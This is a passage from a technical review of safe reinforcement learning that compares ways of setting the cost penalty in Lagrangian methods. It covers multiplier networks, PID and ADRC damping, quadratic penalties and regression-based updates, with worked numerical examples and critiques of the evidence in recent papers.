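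Adding up the observed costs to the end of the episode would restore the warning but add noise. If a state leads to a crash of cost 1 in 10% of episodes, and discounting is negligible, its expected cost is 0.1. A single episode gives either 0 or 1, so the multiplier needs many visits to that state to respond correctly. The episodes must also come from the current policy, which gives up the main benefit of a replay buffer.

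Predicting the whole distribution of future cost is a newer option. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, combine several critics that each predict a set of quantiles. On five navigation tasks with ten seeds, the bias of their estimates approached zero during training, while the comparison methods, including the one by Wu and colleagues, were either too cautious or unstable. The multiplier was again a scalar, and the new critics still underestimated cost early in training.

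For a first multiplier network, two critics and a few sampled actions are the easiest additions. If test episodes still show underestimated costs, the next thing to try is a larger set of critics with a small margin, which has the clearest evidence from ablation tests.

### Sparse and dense costs

Some of the critic's early error comes from sparse cost signals, which are 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. If 0.1% of the transitions in a replay buffer carry a cost, about 77% of batches of 256 contain none, and those batches give the critic no direct evidence of danger. Li and colleagues found that in navigation tasks with sparse costs, critics underestimated cost early on, while the policies were breaking their constraints. They call this bias the major bottleneck in such tasks. In one sparse task, the critic did not overestimate cost early in training even with the margin used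 by Wu and colleagues.

A dense cost varies with the degree of danger. Seo uses one that grows with the agent's depth inside a hazard, arguing that it allows more precise constraints. Each unsafe step carries more information because the cost distinguishes shallow intrusions from deep ones. But the cost is zero outside the hazard, so the critic must still learn from actual intrusions. A cost that starts to rise before the boundary would give earlier warning, but would also penalise behaviour that is not yet unsafe.

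Sparse and dense costs need different thresholds and penalties. With a sparse cost, unsafe actions on 10% of steps give a discounted cost of 10. If the agent is on average 0.1 deep in a hazard on those steps, the dense cost is only 1. The threshold must then be ten times lower and the penalty about ten times higher for a similar effect. A dense threshold is also harder to interpret, because ten shallow intrusions can add up to the same cost as one deep one. Seo suggests that the different cost signals may explain why FAC behaved differently in the thesis than in the original paper, but did not train it with both.

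### When the entropy bonus works against the penalty

Even an accurate cost critic may predict violations caused by soft actor-critic's entropy bonus, which rewards random actions. Near a hazard, the policy may need to act precisely, but the bonus rewards a wide spread of actions.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a spread σ around the safest action adds ½gσ² to the expected cost, where g measures how sharply cost rises. The policy then minimises

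−κ ln σ + ½λgσ²

where κ is the size of the bonus. The best spread is σ² = κ/(λg), and the extra cost from randomness is κ/(2λ). With κ = 0.2 and λ = 1, this is 0.1, which uses up a threshold of 0.1 completely. A higher penalty reduces the extra cost as long as κ stays fixed.

FAC and the method from Zhang and colleagues instead adjust κ to keep the policy's average randomness near a target. If this kept σ constant in this example, κ would rise in proportion to λ and the extra cost would never fall. Both terms could then grow until they outweighed the reward. In practice, the target applies to the average over many states, so the policy can be precise near hazards and more random elsewhere.

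Seo trained FAC with several fixed values of κ on Car Goal, in which a car-like robot must reach a target. With κ = 0.001, the return rose until about epoch 200 and then declined towards zero. For every value of κ, the cost generally stayed below that of unconstrained training, so the clearest damage was to the return. Seo then used κ = 0.00001 for the comparisons with other methods. Such a small bonus is a weak explanation for the cost fluctuations described in the previous section, and errors in the cost critic are at least as likely to be the cause.

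A practitioner can check for the conflict by running the trained policy with its average action instead of a sampled one. If the violations mostly disappear, the policy is too random near hazards, and a lower randomness target or a small fixed κ should help. The agent will then explore less and may miss safer routes.

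## Adding damping devised for scalar multipliers

Damping eases the trade-off between a slow multiplier and a fast one by making the penalty respond to the present violation as well as to the sum of past violations. Researchers developed almost all damping methods for scalar multipliers and have rarely tested them on multiplier networks.

### Proportional and derivative terms

Control engineers would call dual ascent integral control, because the multiplier is a running sum of past violations times a gain. Stooke and colleagues speed up its response by adding two terms:

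λ = max(0, K_P × violation + K_I × I + K_D × rise)

Here I is the running sum of violations, with a floor of zero, and "rise" is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D scale the proportional, integral and derivative terms that give PID its name. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is ordinary dual ascent.

Suppose the limit is 25, the gains are K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, and I is 40 when the cost rises from 28 to 30. The PID penalty becomes 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 1.15, compared with 0.45 under dual ascent. If the cost then drops to 22, the PID penalty falls to −0.3 + 0.42 = 0.12, compared with 0.42 under dual ascent. The PID penalty is therefore higher during the violation and lower soon after it ends.

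Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO on simulated robots. In a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations of dual ascent at all four cost limits they tried. Across four tasks, proportional control reduced the total constraint violation during training when the integral gain K_I was below 0.1. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the button task.

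Raising K_I alone also made the cost oscillations smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but the return fell. With K_I = 0.1 in the button task, the penalty jumped between its extremes from one update to the next. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the penalty stayed fairly steady and the policy kept improving its return.

### The quadratic penalty

The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on violation, with weight ρ, to the policy's objective. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used it in an algorithm called APPO. For one constraint, the policy minimises

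−return + (ρ/2) × max(λ/ρ + violation, 0)²

and the gradient of the second term is the gradient of the cost multiplied by max(λ + ρ × violation, 0). The policy therefore responds as if this were the multiplier. With λ = 2 and ρ = 4, the effective penalty is 2 at the limit, 3 at a violation of 0.25 and 1 at a slack of 0.25. It disappears once the slack reaches 0.5, so the penalty starts to act before the policy breaks the constraint.

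After each policy update, APPO sets λ to this effective penalty, which is the dual target. The multiplier is still necessary because the gradient of a quadratic penalty is zero at the constraint limit. In the one-parameter example, the penalty alone would leave a violation of 1/(1 + ρ), or 0.17 at ρ = 5. Dai and colleagues prove that with the multiplier, any ρ above some finite value gives the same solutions as the constrained problem.

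They also derive that the violation near the optimum is approximately (λ* − λ)/ρ, where λ* is the correct multiplier. APPO therefore raises ρ by a fixed factor whenever the measured violation exceeds 1/ρ.

On each of eight robot tasks, APPO's return was at least as high as dual ascent's, and its average cost stayed within the limit. The differences were small in several tasks, and the costs varied widely between runs. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also found that a quadratic penalty made a scalar multiplier steadier, with a policy that generates actions by gradually removing noise. The penalty adds almost no computation. In the paper's timings, soft actor-critic took about 10 seconds with or without it.

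### What damping does in the one-parameter example

Let x be the violation, y the error in the multiplier and η the multiplier's speed relative to the policy, as before. Adding ½ρx² to the policy's objective changes the two equations to

dx/dt = −(1 + ρ)x − y

dy/dt = ηx

which give s² + (1 + ρ)s + η = 0. Oscillation now starts at η = (1 + ρ)²/4 instead of 1/4. At ρ = 5 the limit is 9, so the multiplier can be 36 times faster before it oscillates. The gain is larger still when the reward pulls the policy back only weakly. For the flatter objective with h = 0.1, the same penalty raises the limit from 0.0025 to 6.5.

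A proportional term has the same effect while the constraint is active. The policy uses λ + K_P x instead of λ, so K_P replaces ρ in the equation. Both kinds of damping disappear if there is enough slack to bring the total penalty to zero.

A derivative term instead changes the equation to

(1 + K_D)s² + (1 + K_P)s + η = 0

and lowers the limit to (1 + K_P)²/(4(1 + K_D)). With K_D = 1, the limit is half as high. Stooke and colleagues' general analysis also finds that this term weakens the damping. Its advantage is that it can raise the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the limit. Because their rule ignores falling costs, the equation applies only while the cost is rising.

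Raising λ from 0 to 1 takes a net violation of 1/η, with or without damping. At η = 0.25 that is 4 units, and a penalty of ρ = 5 only spreads them over a longer period as smaller violations. Using the higher limit on η reduces the total, to 0.11 at η = 9.

The policy's step size limits how strong the damping can be. With the step size of 0.5 from the first section, ρ = 5 multiplies the policy's deviation by 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2 at each step, so the policy diverges. At ρ = 1, the same discrete run approaches the limit without overshooting, but more slowly. After seven rounds θ is 1.09, compared with 0.89 without damping.

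The program also has to update a proportional term as the policy changes. If it holds the term fixed while the policy settles, each round multiplies the deviation by about −K_P, so the deviation diverges when K_P is above 1. A quadratic penalty in the policy's loss avoids this delay because each policy step recomputes the violation. If the program recomputes the proportional term just as often, both methods give the policy exactly the same gradient.

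Critic lag can still destabilise the damped system. With a critic of speed κ, the system becomes unstable when η reaches (1 + κ)(1 + ρ), so damping raises the stability limit by a factor of 1 + ρ. But strong damping based on an outdated estimate itself causes oscillations. If the critic is as fast as the policy and the multiplier is very slow, each swing at ρ = 5 is 6% as large as the one a full cycle earlier, compared with 53% at ρ = 100.

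### Mixed results for PID control

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) first compared automatically updated multipliers with the best fixed multiplier on four navigation tasks, using ten seeds and a cost limit of 25. Dual ascent matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and earned a higher return on the other two. With dual ascent, the policy increased its reward first and corrected its violations later, whereas a fixed penalty made it cautious from the start.

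They then compared dual ascent with proportional-integral control on six seeds. Proportional-integral control made the multiplier smoother but did not always reduce the share of time spent above the limit, counted from when a run first reached it. That share fell from 44.7% to 17.3% on the Circle task and from 20.8% to 2.2% on Push, but rose from 24.4% to 26.6% on Button. On Goal, the runs with proportional-integral control never reached the limit.

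The gains probably explain much of this. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001, while dual ascent had a step size of 0.035. Over 500 updates, a steady violation of 10 would add only 0.5 to the integral term, and the proportional term would contribute 0.001. The experiment therefore compares a fast multiplier with a very slow one and provides little evidence about the effect of damping.

PID control also has mixed results in other comparisons. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and dual ascent, even after considerable tuning. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, PID control had a higher return than dual ascent on three tasks and a lower one on five. On Point Goal, its return was 11.3, compared with 16.2 for dual ascent, although both methods met the cost limit. They attribute PID control's practical difficulties to its sensitivity to the three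 gains.

### Two newer controllers

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (January 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this sensitivity with a two-part method that uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who trained a multiplier network by regression.

The first is a moving cost target that starts at the current cost and gradually approaches the limit, so the multiplier doesn't push the policy to remove the whole violation at once. With a starting cost of 60, a limit of 25, no initial trend and a speed of 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 updates and 26 after 50.

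The second part is an observer, a running estimate of everything that changes the cost apart from the multiplier, such as policy updates and noise. After some algebra, the rule turns out to be PID control around the moving target, with gains

K_P = k_p + ωk_d, K_I = ωk_p, K_D = k_d + ω

where k_p and k_d are constants and ω is the observer's speed. The method estimates a safe lower bound for ω from recent costs, so one number adjusts all three gains during training.

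With PPO and five seeds, it had the lowest share of training episodes above the limit on all four of these tasks:

| Task | Dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Button | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
| Car Circle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% |
| Racecar Goal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| Racecar Push | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% |

Both parts seem to help. In an ablation on Racecar Goal, the full method exceeded the limit in 33% of episodes, compared with 65% without the moving target, 54% without the observer and 79% for PID. However, the method can substantially reduce the return. In a hopping task with TRPO, a relative of PPO, violations fell from 39% of episodes to 1%, but the return fell from 1,448 to 1,081. The average cost there was 12, less than half the paper's listed limit of 25, so the policy was probably more cautious than necessary.

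*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, called SDLA. It adds a term λ²/(2β) to the multiplier's objective, so that the multiplier's best response to a fixed policy is λ = β × violation, up to the cap, rather than a switch between zero and the cap. This is proportional control with no integral term, so on its own it would leave a permanent violation whenever the policy needs a penalty to satisfy the constraint.

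SDLA counters this by starting the penalty early. It adds to the average cost a second cost estimate that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. If all episodes have the same cost c, the formula reduces to λ = β(2c − d). With the default β = 0.1 and d = 25, λ becomes positive above a cost of 12.5 and reaches 2.5 at the limit. A short numerical search finds λ after each batch, so there is no multiplier learning rate to tune.

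In running tasks with PPO, SDLA reduced the share of updates above the cost limit from 38.7% under dual ascent to 6.7% for a simulated ant, and from 41.7% to 13.0% for a two-legged walker. Its average multiplier step was about ten times larger than dual ascent's in both tasks. The cost is therefore a better measure of damping than the smoothness of the multiplier curve.

Only part of SDLA's improvement comes from the early start. A variant with a fixed starting point of d/2 and the same slope at constant cost exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on the ant task, against 6.7% for SDLA. On HASARD, a benchmark of video-game tasks played from first-person images, SDLA met the average cost limit in all 18 settings. PID control met it in nine and exceeded it by at most 5% in the others. The PID results came from archived runs, so this comparison is less controlled than the one on the ant task.

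### What carries over to a multiplier network

A quadratic penalty transfers easily, because the program can compute it separately at each state. The policy then uses

max(λ(s) + ρ × violation(s), 0)

where λ(s) comes from the multiplier network and the violation from the cost critic. The second term never passes through the multiplier network, so it avoids that network's spill-over. The critic and the policy are also networks, and can still spread errors between states.

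In the two-state example, one update raised the penalty at the safe state A by 0.3, although A had a slack of 0.2. With ρ = 5, the new term contributes −1 at A, which cancels this mistaken increase. The term also helps with forgetting. If the network has lost its penalty at B and the critic predicts a violation of 1 there, the term adds a penalty of 5 without waiting for a multiplier update.

This correction is weak when the threshold is small. With d = 0.1 and ρ = 5, the slack can't exceed 0.1, so the correction can cancel a false penalty of at most 0.5. It would hardly change a map on which the network's penalty is high almost everywhere.

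Infeasible states have the opposite problem. Their violation can reach 99.9 at the same threshold, which adds a penalty of about 500 to the network's output. Capping the output alone does not limit this penalty, so the cap should apply to the sum of the two. A simple way is to clip the sum between 0 and λ_max and use it as a fixed weight on the predicted cost in the policy's loss. Below the cap, this gives the same gradient as the quadratic penalty.

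The program must also square the violations before averaging them. With expected costs of 2 and 18 and a limit of 10, the violations are −8 and +8, so they average to zero and a penalty on the average has no effect.

Integral and derivative terms require a record of past violations at each state. The multiplier network serves as this record for the integral term, but as in any shared network, an update at one state can change the values at others and overwrite what was learned earlier. A derivative term requires the earlier violation at the same state, which an agent in a continuous environment almost never revisits. An old copy of the cost critic, evaluated at the current state, could estimate that violation. Actor-critic methods already keep a slowly updated copy, so this might add little computation, but the difference between the old and current estimates would mix real changes in the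 policy with the critic's own learning.

The two newer controllers are harder to transfer. A moving target for each state would need the cost from that state at the start of training, although a single threshold that tightens over time would be easy to add. SDLA compares whole episodes, so a per-state version would need many episodes from similar states.

Its term λ²/(2β) could be useful by itself. It changes the multiplier's training signal to violation − λ(s)/β, so the higher the penalty, the more strongly the term lowers it. Plain dual ascent has no such correction. The term would also keep an infeasible state's own updates from raising the penalty above β times the violation. The drawback is that states that need a penalty are left with a violation of λ/β, which is 0.2 for a penalty of 2 and β = 10.

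### What has been tested on networks

| Method | Extra memory for each state | Test on a multiplier network |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty | None | Yes, but not on its own against a plain network |
| PID control | Past violations | None found |
| ADRC | Past violations and a moving target | None found |
| SDLA | Many episodes from similar states | None found |

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test. Their regression method includes a quadratic penalty at each state. In an ablation, they kept the penalty but trained the network by gradient ascent, and training oscillated more than with regression. A quadratic penalty therefore doesn't remove the problems of ascent. The ablation doesn't show how much the penalty helps, because that would require a run with the same network and settings but no penalty.

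Zhang and colleagues also compared PID control and a version of APPO, both built on soft actor-critic. Each reduced the oscillations somewhat but often lowered return too. They present the APPO result as evidence about multiplier networks. However, the original APPO has a scalar multiplier, and they say only that they moved it to soft actor-critic, so their version may not have used a multiplier network.

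Two related papers also do not isolate the effect of damping on a multiplier network. *NLBAC* (Zhao et al., 2025) applies an augmented Lagrangian to state-wise constraints, partly because dual ascent is sensitive to its settings. *PPO-EAL* (2026) combines an augmented Lagrangian with a derivative-type correction and uses one multiplier per constraint.

### Noise and tuning

Damping passes critic errors to the policy faster than dual ascent alone. With ρ = 5, an error of 0.2 in the predicted cost changes the penalty by 1 at once. Dual ascent with a step size of 0.01 would need 500 updates with the same error to do this. The errors also don't cancel in safe states, because the penalty can't go below zero. If λ and the true violation are both zero, and the critic's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average penalty is 0.4.

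Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative inputs over time. A network would need a smoothed prediction for every state. The slow copy of the critic could supply these predictions, but it would add lag. Using two critics and sampling several actions, as described in the previous section, reduces some of the noise without adding lag.

PID control has three gains to tune instead of one, and their best values depend on the units of reward and cost. Stooke and colleagues reduce this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. With this change, learning was almost identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

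For a multiplier network, the quadratic penalty is the best form of damping to try first, since it adds only one setting and needs no memory. A cautious start is a small ρ, such as 1, with a cap on the total penalty. If the cost still swings slowly, ρ can go up. If the policy starts to jitter from step to step, ρ is probably too high for the policy's learning rate or the critic's accuracy. The multiplier's learning rate should stay the same while ρ is being tuned, so that any change in the oscillations comes from the damping. Once the cost is steady, raising the multiplier's learning rate can reduce violations early in training.

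## Replacing gradient ascent with regression to a target

A quadratic penalty stabilises the policy, but the multiplier network still learns only from the constraint violation. Zhang and colleagues' augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM) method instead computes a target penalty for each state and fits the network to it by regression, much as one trains a value network.

### One training cycle of ALaM

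Like FAC, ALaM builds on soft actor-critic. It updates the critics and the policy with a gradient step at every iteration, using a learning rate of 0.0001, but updates the multiplier network only once every 200 steps.

1. The policy minimises soft actor-critic's usual loss plus the average of

   λ(s) m(s) + (ρ/2) m(s)², where m(s) = max(violation(s), −λ(s)/ρ).

   If the slack at a state exceeds λ(s)/ρ, the added term is constant and no longer affects the policy.

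2. After 200 such steps, the program computes the dual target

   T(s) = max(λ(s) + ρ × violation(s), 0).

3. The multiplier network takes five gradient steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001, to reduce the average of (λ_w(s) − T(s))².

4. The program takes the root mean square of m(s) over a batch. If it exceeds 1/ρ, ρ rises by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

The regression target for the multiplier is max(λ + ρ × violation, 0), which comes from comparing two optimality conditions. When the policy has minimised its loss, the reward gradient balances the cost gradient multiplied by this value. At the solution of the constrained problem, the reward gradient balances the cost gradient multiplied by the optimal λ. Setting the new multiplier equal to the target makes the two conditions match.

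This works very well if every step is exact. In the one-parameter example from the first section, the policy settles where the violation is (1 − λ)/(1 + ρ). Each update then divides the multiplier's error by 1 + ρ, so λ never overshoots, however large ρ is. With ρ = 5 and a start at zero, λ goes to 0.83, 0.97 and 0.995 in three rounds.

The rule for ρ resembles APPO's, with a cap added. ρ never falls, and it probably reaches the cap early in most runs. Going from 1 to 5 takes 162 increases, or 32,400 gradient steps. A few states with large violations are enough to keep ρ rising. If 1% of the batch has a violation of 10 and m is zero elsewhere, the root mean square is 1, which exceeds 1/ρ for any ρ above 1. The list of settings does not include a starting value for ρ.

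### The first regression step is an ascent step

Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient ascent on the network's weights distorts the intended change in the penalties, and that regression follows that change more accurately. The argument holds if the network fits the target closely, but not for the first gradient step.

The gradient of the regression loss is −2 E[(T(s) − λ_w(s)) × ∇_w λ_w(s)]. Wherever the target is positive, T(s) − λ_w(s) is just ρ × violation(s), so the gradient becomes

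−2ρ E[violation(s) × ∇_w λ_w(s)].

Gradient descent on the regression loss with learning rate β gives FAC's ascent rule with α = 2ρβ. For example, ρ = 5 and β = 0.00001 give α = 0.0001. The kernel k is also unchanged, so a dangerous state still raises the penalty at its safe neighbour by the same amount.

The factor 2ρ may matter less than it seems, because ALaM's optimiser, RAD, probably cancels much of it. *Conformal Symplectic Optimization for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes RAD as closely related to Adam, with a separate step size for each weight, and a constant factor in the gradient has little effect on Adam's updates.

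The equivalence is an instance of a more general result. In *Target-based Surrogates for Stochastic Optimization*, Lavington, Vaswani and colleagues (2023) studied losses that depend on a model's outputs. They take a gradient step in the outputs, then use the result as a fixed target and fit the model to it with one or more inner steps. With one inner step, the method is ordinary gradient descent on the weights. In linear regression, fitting the target exactly gives Newton's method, which corrects for overlap between the inputs. Intermediate numbers of inner steps give updates between these two.

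Regression can differ from gradient ascent in two ways. Its later steps can move towards a fixed target, and the floor at zero changes the signal at safe states.

### What a frozen target changes

The safe state A and the dangerous state B from the earlier example have violations of −0.2 and +1. The value of k is 1 between each state and itself and 0.5 between A and B. If both penalties start at 1 and ρ is 1, the targets are 0.8 at A and 2 at B. Each step changes the output at a state by 0.5 × k × the remaining gap between target and output, summed over A and B.

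| Step | A, frozen target | B, frozen target | A, recomputed target | B, recomputed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.74 | 1.45 | 2.35 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.81 | 1.60 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 3.25 |

The first step is the same whether the target is frozen or recomputed, and it wrongly raises the penalty at A. With a frozen target, this error widens the gap between the penalty and its target at A and narrows the gap at B, so the next steps push the penalty at A back down. If the program recomputes the target from the current penalties at each step, the target moves with the network and the gaps stay the same, so five regression steps are equivalent to five steps of gradient ascent.

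The theory behind ALaM uses a frozen target, computed with the multiplier from the previous round. It is less clear whether the practical loss also freezes the target. That loss contains the current network's output inside a stop-gradient operator, which makes the program treat the output as a constant when it computes derivatives but does not stop it from changing at the next step. The pseudocode repeats the gradient step on this loss and mentions no saved copy of the network. Read literally, it recomputes the target every time. The paper links to no code that would show whether the target is frozen in practice.

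In an older method, described in *Self-Supervised Primal-Dual Learning for Constrained Optimization*, Park and Van Hentenryck (2022) trained one network to solve families of optimisation problems and a second, with the same dual target, to predict the multipliers for each problem. Before each fit, they freeze a copy of the multiplier network because the update rule uses both the old and the new multipliers.

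Their fits are also far more thorough. In the tests on quadratic programs, the whole run had ten fits, each lasting 500 passes through about 8,300 training problems, or roughly 21,000 gradient steps. By contrast, if ALaM takes one gradient step per environment step, its 4 million steps contain 20,000 fits of five steps each.

On problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints, Park and Van Hentenryck report an average gap to the optimal objective of 0.18%, compared with 0.68% for a network trained with a fixed penalty, and much smaller constraint violations. But their constraints are known formulas, and their training problems do not change as the network improves. They also did not compare regression with gradient ascent on the multiplier network, so their results show only that a network can learn this target under these favourable conditions.

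Five steps at ALaM's learning rate may be too few for freezing the target to matter. Suppose the network's gradients add up to 500 in size, a guess that seemed plausible in the earlier comparison of networks with scalars. One step at a rate of 0.00001 then changes a penalty by at most about 0.005, and five steps change it by at most about 0.025. At ρ = 5, a violation of 1 puts the target 5 above the current penalty, so the fit closes at most about 0.5% of the gap. A frozen target and a moving one give nearly the same result when the penalty moves so little. The network would get close to its target only at states with a violation of around 0.01 or less. Anyone training such a network can check this by measuring how much of the gap a fit closes.

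Freezing adds little overhead, so it should be included. The program should save a copy of the network rather than a list of target values, because the copy can supply targets for fresh batches. Lavington and colleagues point out that exactly fitting the targets from a random sample does not, on average, give the same weights as fitting the full set. Many steps on a single batch of 256 would therefore fit that batch at the expense of other states.

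### The floor at zero

The max in the dual target keeps the target from falling below zero, so regression barely pushes down a penalty that is already almost zero. The ascent rule for networks lacks this limit, and a safe state's penalty is pushed down in proportion to its slack however small the penalty is. This push has little effect at the safe state, but it can lower the penalty at a dangerous neighbour, which is how a network forgets hazards that the agent has stopped visiting.

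Suppose a safe state has a slack of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.01, and ρ is 5. The floor raises the target from −0.49 to zero, which reduces the gap between the target and the current penalty from 0.5 to 0.01. The state's gradient on the shared weights is then 50 times smaller, and it disappears when the penalty is zero. A softplus output layer already shrinks this gradient as the penalty falls, and the floor shrinks it further.

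This difference does not depend on a frozen target, so it exists under either reading of the pseudocode. It may well explain part of ALaM's stability, although Zhang and colleagues do not discuss it.

The floor doesn't help with the opposite error, a penalty that is too high at a safe state, because the small tolerance still limits how strongly training lowers the penalty there.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

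Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution of the dual problem, and that any limit point of the policies is a globally optimal policy for the constrained problem. The multipliers' convergence is "weak", meaning that weighted averages of the multiplier over the states converge. In a continuous state space, the multiplier can still fluctuate between neighbouring states on ever finer scales.

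The proof treats each update as a proximal-point step on the dual problem, which improves the dual objective while penalising distance from the previous multiplier. The distance to every optimal multiplier therefore never increases from one round to the next, which rules out growing oscillations.

The assumptions are much stronger than anything a real run satisfies:

- **The return is concave in the policy, and the predicted cost is convex.** Averaging two safe policies must then give another safe policy. In driving, it often does not. Steering left around an obstacle is safe and so is steering right, but the average of the two goes straight into it. Proofs in this field usually obtain convexity by describing a policy through how often it visits each state and action. The paper explains that this is hard to do with infinitely many constraints and assumes convexity instead.
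- **The policy minimises its loss exactly in each round.** ALaM allows 200 gradient steps. By the estimate made earlier for FAC, the cost critic alone may need about 20,000 to register most of a uniform change in cost.
- **The network fits the dual target exactly.** Five small steps are unlikely to achieve this.
- **An optimal multiplier exists.** The proof measures the distance to one, so it has nothing to measure if there is none.

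The last assumption may fail even when every state is feasible. Slater's condition, which usually guarantees a finite multiplier, requires a policy with slack, meaning one whose predicted cost is strictly below the limit. In the strict form of the constraint the limit is zero, and since costs are never negative, no policy can meet this condition. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues raise the limit to 0.1 to prevent excessive caution, which also allows a policy to have slack.

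### Infeasible states under regression

No finite multiplier is optimal at an infeasible state, and ALaM's training data almost certainly contains such states. An agent already inside an obstacle has just incurred a cost of 1, so its predicted cost exceeds the limit of 0.1 whatever it does next. The theorem covers only states where an episode can start, but the algorithm trains on all the states in the replay buffer, including those where the agent hit an obstacle.

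The cap on ρ does not limit the target at such a state. In the variant of the one-parameter example where θ cannot go below 1.5, the violation is always 0.5. With ρ = 5, each exact update adds 2.5 to the multiplier, so the multiplier would reach 50,000 after 20,000 updates.

In *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025) show that the solutions converge even when no point satisfies the constraints, approaching the best objective value among the points with the smallest total squared violation. *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization* (2021) had already proved, under more restrictive conditions, that the violation shrinks to its minimum. Meanwhile, the multiplier keeps growing, and under one further condition it stays within a fixed distance of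 the summed penalty weights times the smallest violation.

In an exact, convex problem, the policy could still find the least harmful behaviour despite infeasible states. But this requires a multiplier that can grow without limit and without affecting anything else, which is impossible in a shared network.

The growth also changes what a high penalty means. If λ at an infeasible state is roughly the sum of the violations over all updates, it depends on the length of the run and on how long the agent stays in danger. This is consistent with the heat maps described earlier, where the penalty inside obstacles was lower at high speed, when the agent leaves sooner.

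Regression makes a cap easy to add, since the program can clip the target:

T(s) = min(max(λ(s) + ρ × violation(s), 0), λ_max).

If the cap is 10 and an infeasible state's penalty has drifted to 12, the regression target is 10, so the state's own updates pull the penalty back down. Gradient ascent would push the penalty further up, and the best available fix was to drop the state from the loss. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for convex optimization with priority constraints* (2026) similarly projects its multipliers onto a bounded set to keep the minimisation stable.

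Andrews and colleagues note that methods with bounded multipliers usually let the penalty coefficient ρ go to infinity to compensate for the bound, and that very large penalties make each minimisation hard to solve. ALaM caps ρ at 5 and also clips the target, so the policy might still violate the constraint in some feasible states if λ_max is too low.

### Results on eight tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots and hazards. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged ant, and must stay under a speed limit, reach a goal, circle inside a boundary or press buttons. The researchers trained each method for 4 million steps with five random seeds. The tolerance of 0.1 is strict, allowing about one unsafe step in 1,000 if each has a cost of 1 and they occur evenly over time.

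Four of the seven comparison methods use soft actor-critic with another kind of multiplier: a scalar, a plain multiplier network as in FAC, PID control, and a version of APPO. SAC-FPI applies different policy updates in different regions of the state space. P3O and CRPO learn only from fresh data.

ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost. P3O and CRPO had trouble meeting the constraint even in the easier goal tasks. In the button tasks, these two and the scalar multiplier violated the constraint severely, while PID control, SAC-FPI and the plain network learned overly cautious policies with low returns. ALaM was also steadier than the plain network, as described earlier, and had fewer violations during training.

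The size of the advantage is hard to judge, because the paper reports results as learning curves and one normalised plot, without a table of returns and costs. For the plot, Zhang and colleagues average results over the last 10% of training and rescale each task so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. On that scale, two methods with costs of 1 and 2 look as far apart as two with costs of 1 and 100.

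The comparison may also favour ALaM. The listed settings include no gains for PID control, whose performance is sensitive to them. P3O and CRPO learn only from fresh data, which usually takes more experience than learning with a replay buffer, so 4 million steps may have been too few for them. The paper dates from May 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

### What the ablation can and cannot separate

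The ablation mentioned in the previous section keeps the quadratic penalty but trains the multiplier network by gradient ascent. Over five seeds, this version oscillated more than full ALaM, earned less reward and was less safe. Zhang and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent fails to approximate the dual target and corrupts the penalties at neighbouring states.

The ablation is good evidence that something in the regression update helps. It doesn't show which part, because the two updates may differ in the floor at zero, the possible use of a frozen target, the factor 2ρ and the number of steps. The paper does not give the number of ascent steps or a separate learning rate for the variant. If ascent took one step per cycle at the same rate, regression moved the weights up to 50 times as far under plain gradient descent, and perhaps five times as far under an optimiser like Adam.

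A difference in that direction would make the result more impressive, because a slower multiplier oscillates less in the one-parameter example. But a penalty that reacts too late could also cause the damage, and the curves are not enough to tell the two causes apart.

Three runs with the same number of steps would separate the main explanations. The first would use ascent with its learning rate multiplied by 2ρ, the second regression with a recomputed target, and the third regression with a frozen copy. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the floor, and comparing the last two would show the effect of freezing. Based on the estimates above, the floor could easily matter more than freezing at ALaM's settings.

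### Costs and choice of settings

The extra computation is small. The multiplier network takes five steps for every 200 policy steps, compared with about 17 in FAC, which updates it every 12 policy steps. A thorough fit would require more computation. With 200 multiplier steps per cycle, the multiplier network would train as often as the policy.

ALaM requires more tuning than plain gradient ascent, which needs only a learning rate and an update interval. ALaM adds the number of regression steps and the starting value, growth rate and maximum of ρ. The right maximum depends on the units of the task, as a cap on the penalty does. For example, if all rewards are multiplied by ten, a maximum of 5 gives a tenth as much damping relative to the reward.

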